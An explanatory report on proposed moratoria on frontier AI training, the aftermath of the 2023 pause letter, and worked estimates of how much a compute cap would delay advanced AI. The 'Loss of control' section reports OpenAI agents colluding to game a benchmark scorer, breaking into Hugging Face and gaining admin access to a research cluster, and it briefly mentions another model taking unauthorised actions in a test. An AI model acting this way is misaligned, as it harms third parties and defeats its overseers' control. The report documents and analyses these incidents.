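# What happens to AI development when proposed moratoria on frontier training are not enacted

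## Which moratoria on frontier AI training have been proposed, and what became of them?

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a binding stop on training the most capable AI models, either for a set time or until developers and governments meet stated conditions. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed such stops since March 2023, but no government had enacted one by early December 2026. In 2026 a second set of proposals appeared, largely from inside the AI companies, to slow development without halting it. People often confuse the two kinds of proposal in public debate.

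### What a moratorium would stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In a training run, developers have the model predict pieces of text or attempt tasks, measure its error, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over an enormous body of material, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The size of a run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

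Proposals target frontier training because few organisations can carry it out and the hardware is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, point out that AI chips are expensive, come from a concentrated supply chain, and have to work together in their thousands. Inspectors could look for them through sales records and power consumption. A regulator can also estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. However, algorithms keep improving and reach the same capability with fewer operations, so any fixed limit on compute lets through more capable models every year.

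A moratorium is a binding stop on training, enforceable against developers who continue. A pause is any temporary stop, binding or voluntary, by one company, one country or everyone. Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve while training continues. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman also distinguishes pacing from stopping, and expects progress under pacing to stay rapid but slower than it otherwise could be. The no-moratorium path is the course of AI development if no moratorium comes into force, though lesser restraints, such as testing rules or a company's own delays, may still apply.

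### From six months to "until it is safe"

The first prominent proposal was mostly a request for a voluntary pause. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter to all AI labs. The signatories asked the labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors. If the labs did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" (quoted in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

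The letter's organisers left its scope rather loose. In response to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that compute was a good proxy and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but did not name one. The organisers also expected the governance work to take longer than six months, so the pause was really a way to get racing companies to talk to each other. Its start and end did not depend on how any model behaved. *Coordinated Pausing*, a later proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, has developers stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and contrasts this with earlier calls for a moratorium, which were not tied to such tests.

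Later campaigners asked for a halt that would last until certain conditions were met, rather than for a fixed period. On 22 October 2025 the same institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. More than 800 prominent people had signed at launch, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The operative text is a single sentence with no compute threshold, enforcing body or test for when a consensus exists. Leaving these out probably helped the statement attract such a wide range of signers, but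 it also means that no official could apply it as written.

The civil society call of 29 September 2026 goes further in scope. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the size of the group in its title, and the full text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). These organisations want an immediate worldwide stop to the development, financing, deployment and sale of frontier AI, which would take existing products off the market as well as ending new training. They define frontier AI by its potential for severe or widespread harm. They would lift the moratorium after five conditions were in place:

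- independent certification before release, including proof that a system can be contained and shut down
- disclosure of safety spending, incidents and failed tests
- human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for executives
- a prohibition on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
- strict limits on AI in critical sectors

Several of these would take years to negotiate, so in practice the call is for a long stop.

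### Drafts that someone could enforce

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed proposal. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with two compute thresholds. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal, training between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, and training below 10^22 would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 used. They set it low because they reasoned that nobody knows where danger begins and that a limit set too high would be the worse mistake.

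To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones, and ban clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023) outside monitored sites. Sixteen is a sensible limit because a cluster that size would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. This assumes the chips run at half their maximum speed, which is about 10^15 operations a second each in the 16-bit format common in training, for a combined 8 × 10^15 a second. The cluster would pass the lower threshold in about two weeks, however, so small secret runs in the monitored band would remain possible.

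Algorithmic progress would slowly undo these measures, so the draft also restricts research, which inspectors would police through interviews and whistleblowers. This is surely the hardest part to verify, because ideas can be developed without large facilities. States that refuse to join would face sanctions and, at the extreme, action to disrupt their projects. The drafters want global coverage because they expect narrower stops to fail quickly. If only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and if the US and China both paused, someone else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The drafters think the halt might have to last decades, and they write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

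On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that is the nearest legislative proposal to a moratorium. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). After the pause, firms would submit plans before development and obtain approval before release. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the ban would cover "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues describe 2025 models as lying to their users, so on a broad reading the ban would cover products in everyday use. Much would depend on how the department wrote its rules.

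### The proposals that ask for pacing

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the signers did not ask anyone to pause or slow down at that point. They wanted the option to be available later. According to Fortune (2026), there was no way to verify a slowdown or to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

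Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signers, then published two essays that explicitly reject a pause, though many readers took them as support for one. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei also thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because safety researchers could have learned too little from the models of that time.

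In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors), and pacing of the frontier generally. According to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), the speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, during which a newly trained frontier model may not help develop the next one.

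The table sets the proposals side by side, in order of date.

| Proposal | Scope | Trigger | Length | Enforcement | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediate | At least six months | Voluntary; governments as fallback | Labs kept training; no government stepped in |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Immediate | Until scientific consensus and public support | None in the text | Over 50,000 signatures; no prohibition in force |
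| MIRI draft agreement, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, plus some research | Entry into force | Possibly decades | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions | A draft without state sponsors |
| Pacing the Frontier letter, July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI development | A future decision to slow down | Open | For governments to design | Company endorsements; no international mechanism |
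| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence; advanced AI in general | Enactment | Permanent for the first; until federal rules exist for the second | New department, prison terms | Not law |
| Civil society call, September 2026 | Development, financing, deployment and sale of frontier AI | Immediate | Until five conditions hold | Governments, then a binding treaty | No government has acted on it |
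| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | Rate of improvement; no halt | New frontier models | Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days | Evaluators now, legislation later | Partial voluntary adoption; no pacing law |

### Where things stood in December 2026

No binding moratorium on frontier training existed anywhere, but the idea was being debated more actively than at any time since 2023. On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that the US industry should not pause unilaterally. *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he thought a global pause including China was worth attempting, though he rated the chances of China joining as "very low". A day later, in an interview with Popli, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on advanced model development and on data centre construction (*Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced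 AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

Congress had passed none of this. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills waiting in committee while Democrats prepare to take both chambers in January 2027. The new majority somewhat improves the Sanders–Casar bill's prospects, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who has denounced a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could also veto it if it passed. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert interviewed by Newsweek, doubted that any legal mechanism exists for the federal government to mandate an industry-wide pause.

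### What "not enacted" can mean

Proposals can fail in several ways, with different results. The companies that received the 2023 letter carried on as before. On 13 September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium outright, telling CNN that it would let China pull ahead (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Governments can also adopt something weaker instead. On the day of the civil society call, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A proposal can also be held for later. MIRI's drafters wrote theirs for a time when leaders want it, and a refusal this year is weak evidence of what the same leaders would do after a serious accident.

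AI development without a moratorium can take more than one path. A path with audits, waiting periods and outside evaluators may differ more from an unrestrained race than from a short pause, so a comparison "with and without a moratorium" means little until someone specifies the alternative.

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds, for example that AI will automate most AI research by 2029 if no moratorium comes into force. If none does, anyone can check the forecast in 2029. A counterfactual claim, such as Amodei's verdict on a 2023 pause, is about what a moratorium would have changed. Another example is how much later today's models would have arrived if the labs had paused training for six months in 2023. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so such claims depend on assumptions about how companies, rivals and researchers would have behaved.

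Subtracting one conditional forecast from another does not give the effect of a moratorium, because governments would probably adopt one only in alarming circumstances. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance of a frightening AI accident, and governments impose a moratorium only after such an accident, and then half the time. The later risk of catastrophe is 5% if there is no accident, 30% after an accident without a moratorium, and 20% after an accident with one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would report a 20% risk given a moratorium and about 6% given none, since (0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%) / 0.95 ≈ 6.3%. A reader who compared only those two forecasts might conclude that the moratorium raises the risk, although in this example it lowers the risk after an accident from 30% to 20%.

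## What happened after the 2023 call for a pause was not heeded?

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 is the only prominent moratorium proposal old enough to provide much evidence of what happens when a moratorium is not enacted. AI companies have since built far larger models, and so far none of the worst outcomes the signatories feared has happened. But in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems without any human telling them to.

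### The six months that the signatories asked for

OpenAI came close to doing what the signatories wanted, though apparently for its own reasons. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5, told the Senate in May that it had no plans to do so within six months, and said in June that GPT-5 was "nowhere close", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, found this ironic. He argues in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that, read carefully, the letter proposed pausing essentially only GPT-5. He guessed that early tests had disappointed OpenAI and that it did not want to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on a weak model. No outsider verified Altman's statements, and a Morgan Stanley analysis that February had inferred from Nvidia's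 chip sales that training was already under way.

Meanwhile, Google was developing Gemini. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest version of the first Gemini took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Gemini is the clearest example of a project that the letter covered, among those known to be under way in those months. A pause in 2023 might therefore have held back Google more than OpenAI, which was ahead.

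The letter's terms did not cover most of what the industry did that summer. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to handle speech and images, Meta rolled out chatbots, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, told a conference in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023). He launched an AI company, xAI, four months after signing.

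Governments discussed AI at length in the same months. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reports that the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies while regulators in Europe and China hurried to finish their rules. But Marcus, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), complained that "no new laws have passed". The signatories had also wanted AI labs and independent experts to agree on shared safety protocols, with outside audits, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody had produced such protocols by September.

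The larger government steps came later. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), a retrospective by the institute's executive director, lists three from the first year after the call: a US executive order on sharing safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. A six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, before the summit in November 2023 and the vote in March 2024. Governments might have moved faster during a pause, but they might also have felt less urgency.

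### What grew in the meantime

Training runs became much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, an xAI model from early 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, roughly 22 times as many as GPT-4. It was the largest run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had signed the letter calling for a pause. The list has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, and 14 of them have a higher estimate than GPT-4. For some of those 14, the difference is too small to be sure they used more compute than GPT-4, because Epoch AI infers many of the figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

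The supply of chips also grew. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. By December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could have completed about 70 such runs in that time, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Epoch AI estimates in *Data on AI Models* that developers' spending on training large models has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic looked enormous in 2023, but three years later both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock market listings (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

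Models also became able to complete longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures task length by how long a skilled person would take. In 2025 it estimated that GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing a task of about five minutes, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, had the same chance with a task of about an hour. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked on a set of hacking problems for days. That is how long the agents ran, not how long a skilled person would have taken, but nobody could have expected GPT-4 to do useful work alone for that long in 2023.

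Safety research also grew, though it is harder to count. In March 2024 Google DeepMind published a set of tests for dangerous capabilities such as deception and hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) reports that DeepMind's researchers found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities in the models they tested. In November 2023 Britain set up a government institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Nolan. Some of these efforts resemble what the signatories requested, but they don't show whether safety work has kept up with capabilities.

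### Propaganda and untruth

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) expressed fears about AI as questions, the first of which was whether to "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth".

The early signs of misuse were small. In 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 37 websites that appeared to use AI to rewrite other outlets' articles for advertising money. Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis attacked each other with AI-made audio and pictures during the Republican primary. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought the fear about disinformation was misplaced. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they argued that the hard part had always been distributing disinformation rather than producing it, and that language models do not help much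 with distribution. They pointed out that capable open models had been available for a while, yet no prominent disinformation campaign had used them.

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI-made political material was common. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) puts that spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The increase may be overstated, because it implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, and counters may have missed a lot that year. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

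This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument somewhat, because a campaign with an advertising budget can buy distribution. But AI-made ads are not necessarily false. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others fabricated speech, including a monologue attributed to a Texas Senate candidate. The spending figures also do not measure how many voters believed what they saw. So the fear has largely come true in terms of volume, at least in paid political advertising, but the effect of this material on what people believe remains unknown.

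### Jobs

The second question was "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" Nothing close to that has happened. US unemployment was 3.5% in March 2023 and 4.0% in November 2026.

The details are less reassuring than the unemployment rate. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the Labor Department lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment fell that month because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it would miss anyone who lost a job to AI and then stopped looking. But retirement and lower immigration also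 shrink the labour force, and the totals do not separate these causes.

The November job losses don't look much like automation either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the report "awesomely strong" and thought the economy was running short of workers. But if workers are so scarce, it is odd that hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%.

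National totals could easily hide serious losses in a few occupations. They also cannot show whether power is gradually shifting from workers to a few companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted instead of mass unemployment. Hollywood's writers took that threat seriously in 2023, when they struck for five months and won an agreement under which AI cannot write or rewrite literary material.

### Loss of control

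The remaining two questions were whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace humanity, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". No loss of control on that scale has occurred, but OpenAI lost control of many of its own AI agents for some days in July 2026.

An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer, such as running programs, instead of only answering questions. OpenAI was testing several models on a benchmark of hacking problems. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some problems were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on those began looking for ways to cheat.

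Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal system and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of tricking the automated scorer. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Before the investigation, the public understanding was that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

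The attack was also pointless. The agents had already worked out the strings they needed. They expected OpenAI's scorer to check how they had obtained them, but as far as METR could tell, it didn't.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what this meant. OpenAI's security team uncovered the activity only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

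METR's investigators openly state the limits of their inquiry. They concentrated on about a week in July and read about 1,300 very long transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These limits cast little doubt on the main facts, because OpenAI admits them.

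How relevant the incident is to the letter's fear depends on the motive. Redwood Research described the behaviour as score-seeking and saw no longer-term scheme by the model, Nolan reports. Score-seeking is very different from wanting to rule, but the agents needed no such ambition to get past the barriers around them, cooperate in their hundreds and attack an outside company. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that an equally misaligned and more capable group could cause a catastrophe. Amodei thinks such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The incident alone does not establish either forecast.

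METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most were surely far less serious.

### What supporters and critics had expected

When the six months ran out, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that an immediate pause had never seemed likely and that the real aim was to make it respectable to discuss slowing down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). The letter succeeded by that standard, which is a convenient one to adopt afterwards, though Musk had said much the same in June.

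Tegmark also said that AI had progressed "about as expected" and cited a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2026 and superintelligence within a year after that. Whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined. Systems in late 2026 can do many kinds of expert work, which most people would have found hard to believe in 2023, but they do not yet match people at everything. On a strict definition the forecast was too early, though it was still much closer than the decades that Tegmark said most experts had expected three years before.

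Supporters were too hopeful about legislation. Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the institute's retrospective, told Axios in September 2023 that US legislation might pass in 2024, and Marcus was cautiously optimistic about the following six months. More than three years later, frontier AI bills were still waiting in congressional committees. Aguirre's summary of the first year, that regulation had progressed but "the technology has advanced faster", is true of the whole period.

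Critics of the letter had a mixed record too. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's organisers had lost credibility with AI developers and that this "hurts the cause". Any damage seems to have been temporary, as more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the milder Pacing the Frontier letter in July 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor correctly predicted that connecting models to other software would create new abilities and risks, and that security would be a serious problem. The Hugging Face incident fits both predictions. Their claim that such risks "do not require a leap in the capabilities of the models" was less accurate. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an unusually capable, unreleased research model, and Amodei doubts that the models of 2023 could have acted coherently as agents. Other critics objected that the fear of extinction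 distracted from harms already occurring. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. The letter's four questions mention none of these, so checking whether its fears came true leaves out much of the damage AI has done.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, offers the most sceptical reading of the period. In June 2026 it wrote that AI had spread and improved, "yet humans are still around". It added that unemployment was only 4.3% and the last three jobs reports had shown significant growth. Since then, unemployment has fallen further, but job growth has stopped.

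Humanity's survival since the 2023 letter is only weak evidence against its warning. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" described minds that might "eventually" replace humanity, and gave no date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks AI is equally likely to be harmless or to be dangerous, with the danger including a 3% chance of extinction by the end of 2026. If humanity survives to that date, that person should lower the probability that AI is dangerous from 50% to about 49%, since 0.97 / (0.97 + 1) ≈ 0.49. Survival is strong evidence only against predictions of disaster within these few years.

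The sceptics were also unlucky in their timing, because their post appeared about a month before the Hugging Face incident. Anyone who checked the letter's fears in June 2026 would have found little evidence of loss of control. Harms can arrive long after the decisions that led to them, so a check made in December 2026 may look just as premature in a few years.

### What one history can show

This record cannot show whether the pause was needed, because no one can observe what would have happened if the AI companies had stopped in March 2023. Some people will still read it as proof one way or the other.

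The letter is also hard to judge by later events because it influenced them. Tegmark credits it with bringing about Senate hearings, and Marcus gives it some credit for the attention governments paid to AI. If they are right, the call for a pause led to a public debate instead, and some of the safety work since 2023 may be a result of the letter. Nobody knows how much, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed politicians anyway.

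The value of a pause would also have depended on how people used the time. If it had only delayed every later model by six months, the Hugging Face break-in would have happened in about January 2027, and OpenAI might have been no better prepared. Amodei's objection is that safety researchers had too little to learn from the models of 2023. This is a good argument about technical research, and it is consistent with Google DeepMind's 2024 tests, which found little that was dangerous. The argument is weaker when applied to government, because the signatories also wanted regulators, audits and liability rules, and legislators could have worked on all of those without a more capable model to study.

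The 2023 call for a pause had no enforcement behind it and did not stop the industry. Even a prominent signatory went on to compete. Companies have since paused some training for their own reasons. OpenAI did so for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic for several weeks after incidents with its own models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

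A single event in July 2026 was enough to show that large numbers of AI agents can get around their developer's controls and attack a third party on their own initiative. Before then, one could reasonably doubt this. The event settled that question regardless of what a pause would have done. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones that anyone can download and run without OpenAI's safeguards, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

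## How much sooner does advanced AI arrive without a moratorium?

Without a moratorium, advanced AI would probably arrive one to four months sooner than with a six-month cap on training compute. If companies could catch up fully as soon as the cap ended, it would arrive no sooner. A multi-year moratorium that also covered research could delay advanced AI by years if other countries joined.

### What a training moratorium would stop

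Developers make models more capable by training them with more compute and by finding better algorithms. They find those algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. All of this takes labour, and AI agents now do a growing share of it.

A moratorium on large training runs would directly stop only the growth of training compute. Researchers could keep testing ideas in small runs, with help from existing models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) groups everything that makes models more capable into one category: experiments, data generation, training, and a company's own use of AI for any of these. In its illustrative example, a company uses about two thirds of its compute for this work and about a fifth for serving customers.

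The compute at stake is growing quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. These totals cover all uses, so they don't show how fast training runs have grown. But a company that could not start a large training run would have many chips left for experiments.

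A badly drafted moratorium might also miss some of the training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's index of results from many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Test settings differed between models, so the small gaps mean little, but the larger ones suggest that a limit on pretraining alone would still allow a lot of improvement.

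### A six-month cap, worked through

Suppose a cap holds training runs at their current size for six months while algorithms keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only a sixth of the compute to match a model from the year before. It is reasonable to assume that training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* and about the rate of increase from GPT-4 to Grok-3, almost two years later. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that leading developers could sustain this rate for another one to two years, so it may already be falling.

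Multiplying the two gives effective compute, which grows 5 × 6 = 30-fold a year. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply growth rates:

- training compute: log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70
- algorithms: log₁₀ 6 ≈ 0.78
- both together: log₁₀ 30 ≈ 1.48

Without a cap, effective compute grows by 1.48 powers of ten a year, or 0.74 in six months, which is about 5.5-fold. With a six-month cap, only the algorithms improve, and effective compute grows by 0.39 powers of ten, or about 2.4-fold. The cap therefore reduces growth by 0.35 powers of ten, or 47% of the progress developers would have made. At the normal rate, they need 0.35 / 1.48 ≈ 0.24 years to make up the difference, so the lasting delay is about 2.8 months.

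This assumes that when the cap ends, training runs start growing again from their capped size at the old rate. If companies kept building data centres during the cap and could use all of them on the day it ended, training runs would jump to the size they would have reached without it, and the delay would be zero.

The weakest assumption is that algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, halving research compute slows software progress by 27%, and doubling it speeds progress up by 37%. The delay from a moratorium therefore depends on what companies may do with the chips they can't use for bigger training runs.

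The effect of a cap also depends on how fast training compute would otherwise grow. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than five times GPT-4's total. Growth from GPT-4's total to 10^26 operations over three and a half years is only about 1.6-fold a year. A company on that path gets most of its progress from algorithms, so a cap would slow it only a little.

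| What happens during the six months | Lasting delay with no catch-up |
|---|---|
| Training compute stops growing and research continues as before | 2.8 months |
| Training compute stops growing and companies double their research compute | 1.7 months |
| Training compute stops growing and the rules also halve research compute | 3.7 months |
| Training compute stops growing, after growing only 1.6-fold a year | 1.2 months |
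| Training compute and algorithms both stop improving | 6 months |

The longest delay in the table is one published model's estimate for the case where all compute stops growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It assumes that algorithmic progress results from investment in compute, and it derives from past trends that task length can grow only in proportion to compute. In one projection, based on OpenAI's own compute plans, slower compute growth means agents reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later. However, the model has limited experimental support and assumes that AI cannot rapidly improve its own software without more hardware. It probably overstates the delay from a training moratorium, because experiments could continue under one.

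AI's contribution to research further complicates the estimate. If the speed of research depended only on how capable existing AI was, a three-month delay would push every later milestone back by three months. If the speed also depends on things that continue during the cap, such as chip production, the delay shrinks over time.

The example also leaves out how companies might behave. They might rush to start large runs before the cap took effect, or train in secret. They might also already have stronger unreleased models, so the public could keep getting new models for months and hardly notice the cap.

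### Would a pause only store up progress?

Some people think a pause would be dangerous as well as ineffective because it would build up overhang, which is unused potential such as idle chips or untried methods. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this case in detail. It is a reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy by two outsiders who don't fully accept it.

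Governments and the public need time to adapt to each new level of capability, and safety researchers hope to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. Both are easier if capabilities rise in small steps. The essay adds that a month with very capable models is worth more than a month before they exist, because researchers can study them directly. A pause adds time at today's level of capability but loses some at a higher level, which may be a bad trade.

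One reader who commented on the essay guessed that a six-month pause would leave about three months less time later on, if algorithms and hardware matter equally. In the worked example, developers spend six months under the cap but reach later milestones only 2.8 months late, so the time between the end of the cap and those milestones shrinks by a similar amount, about 3.2 months.

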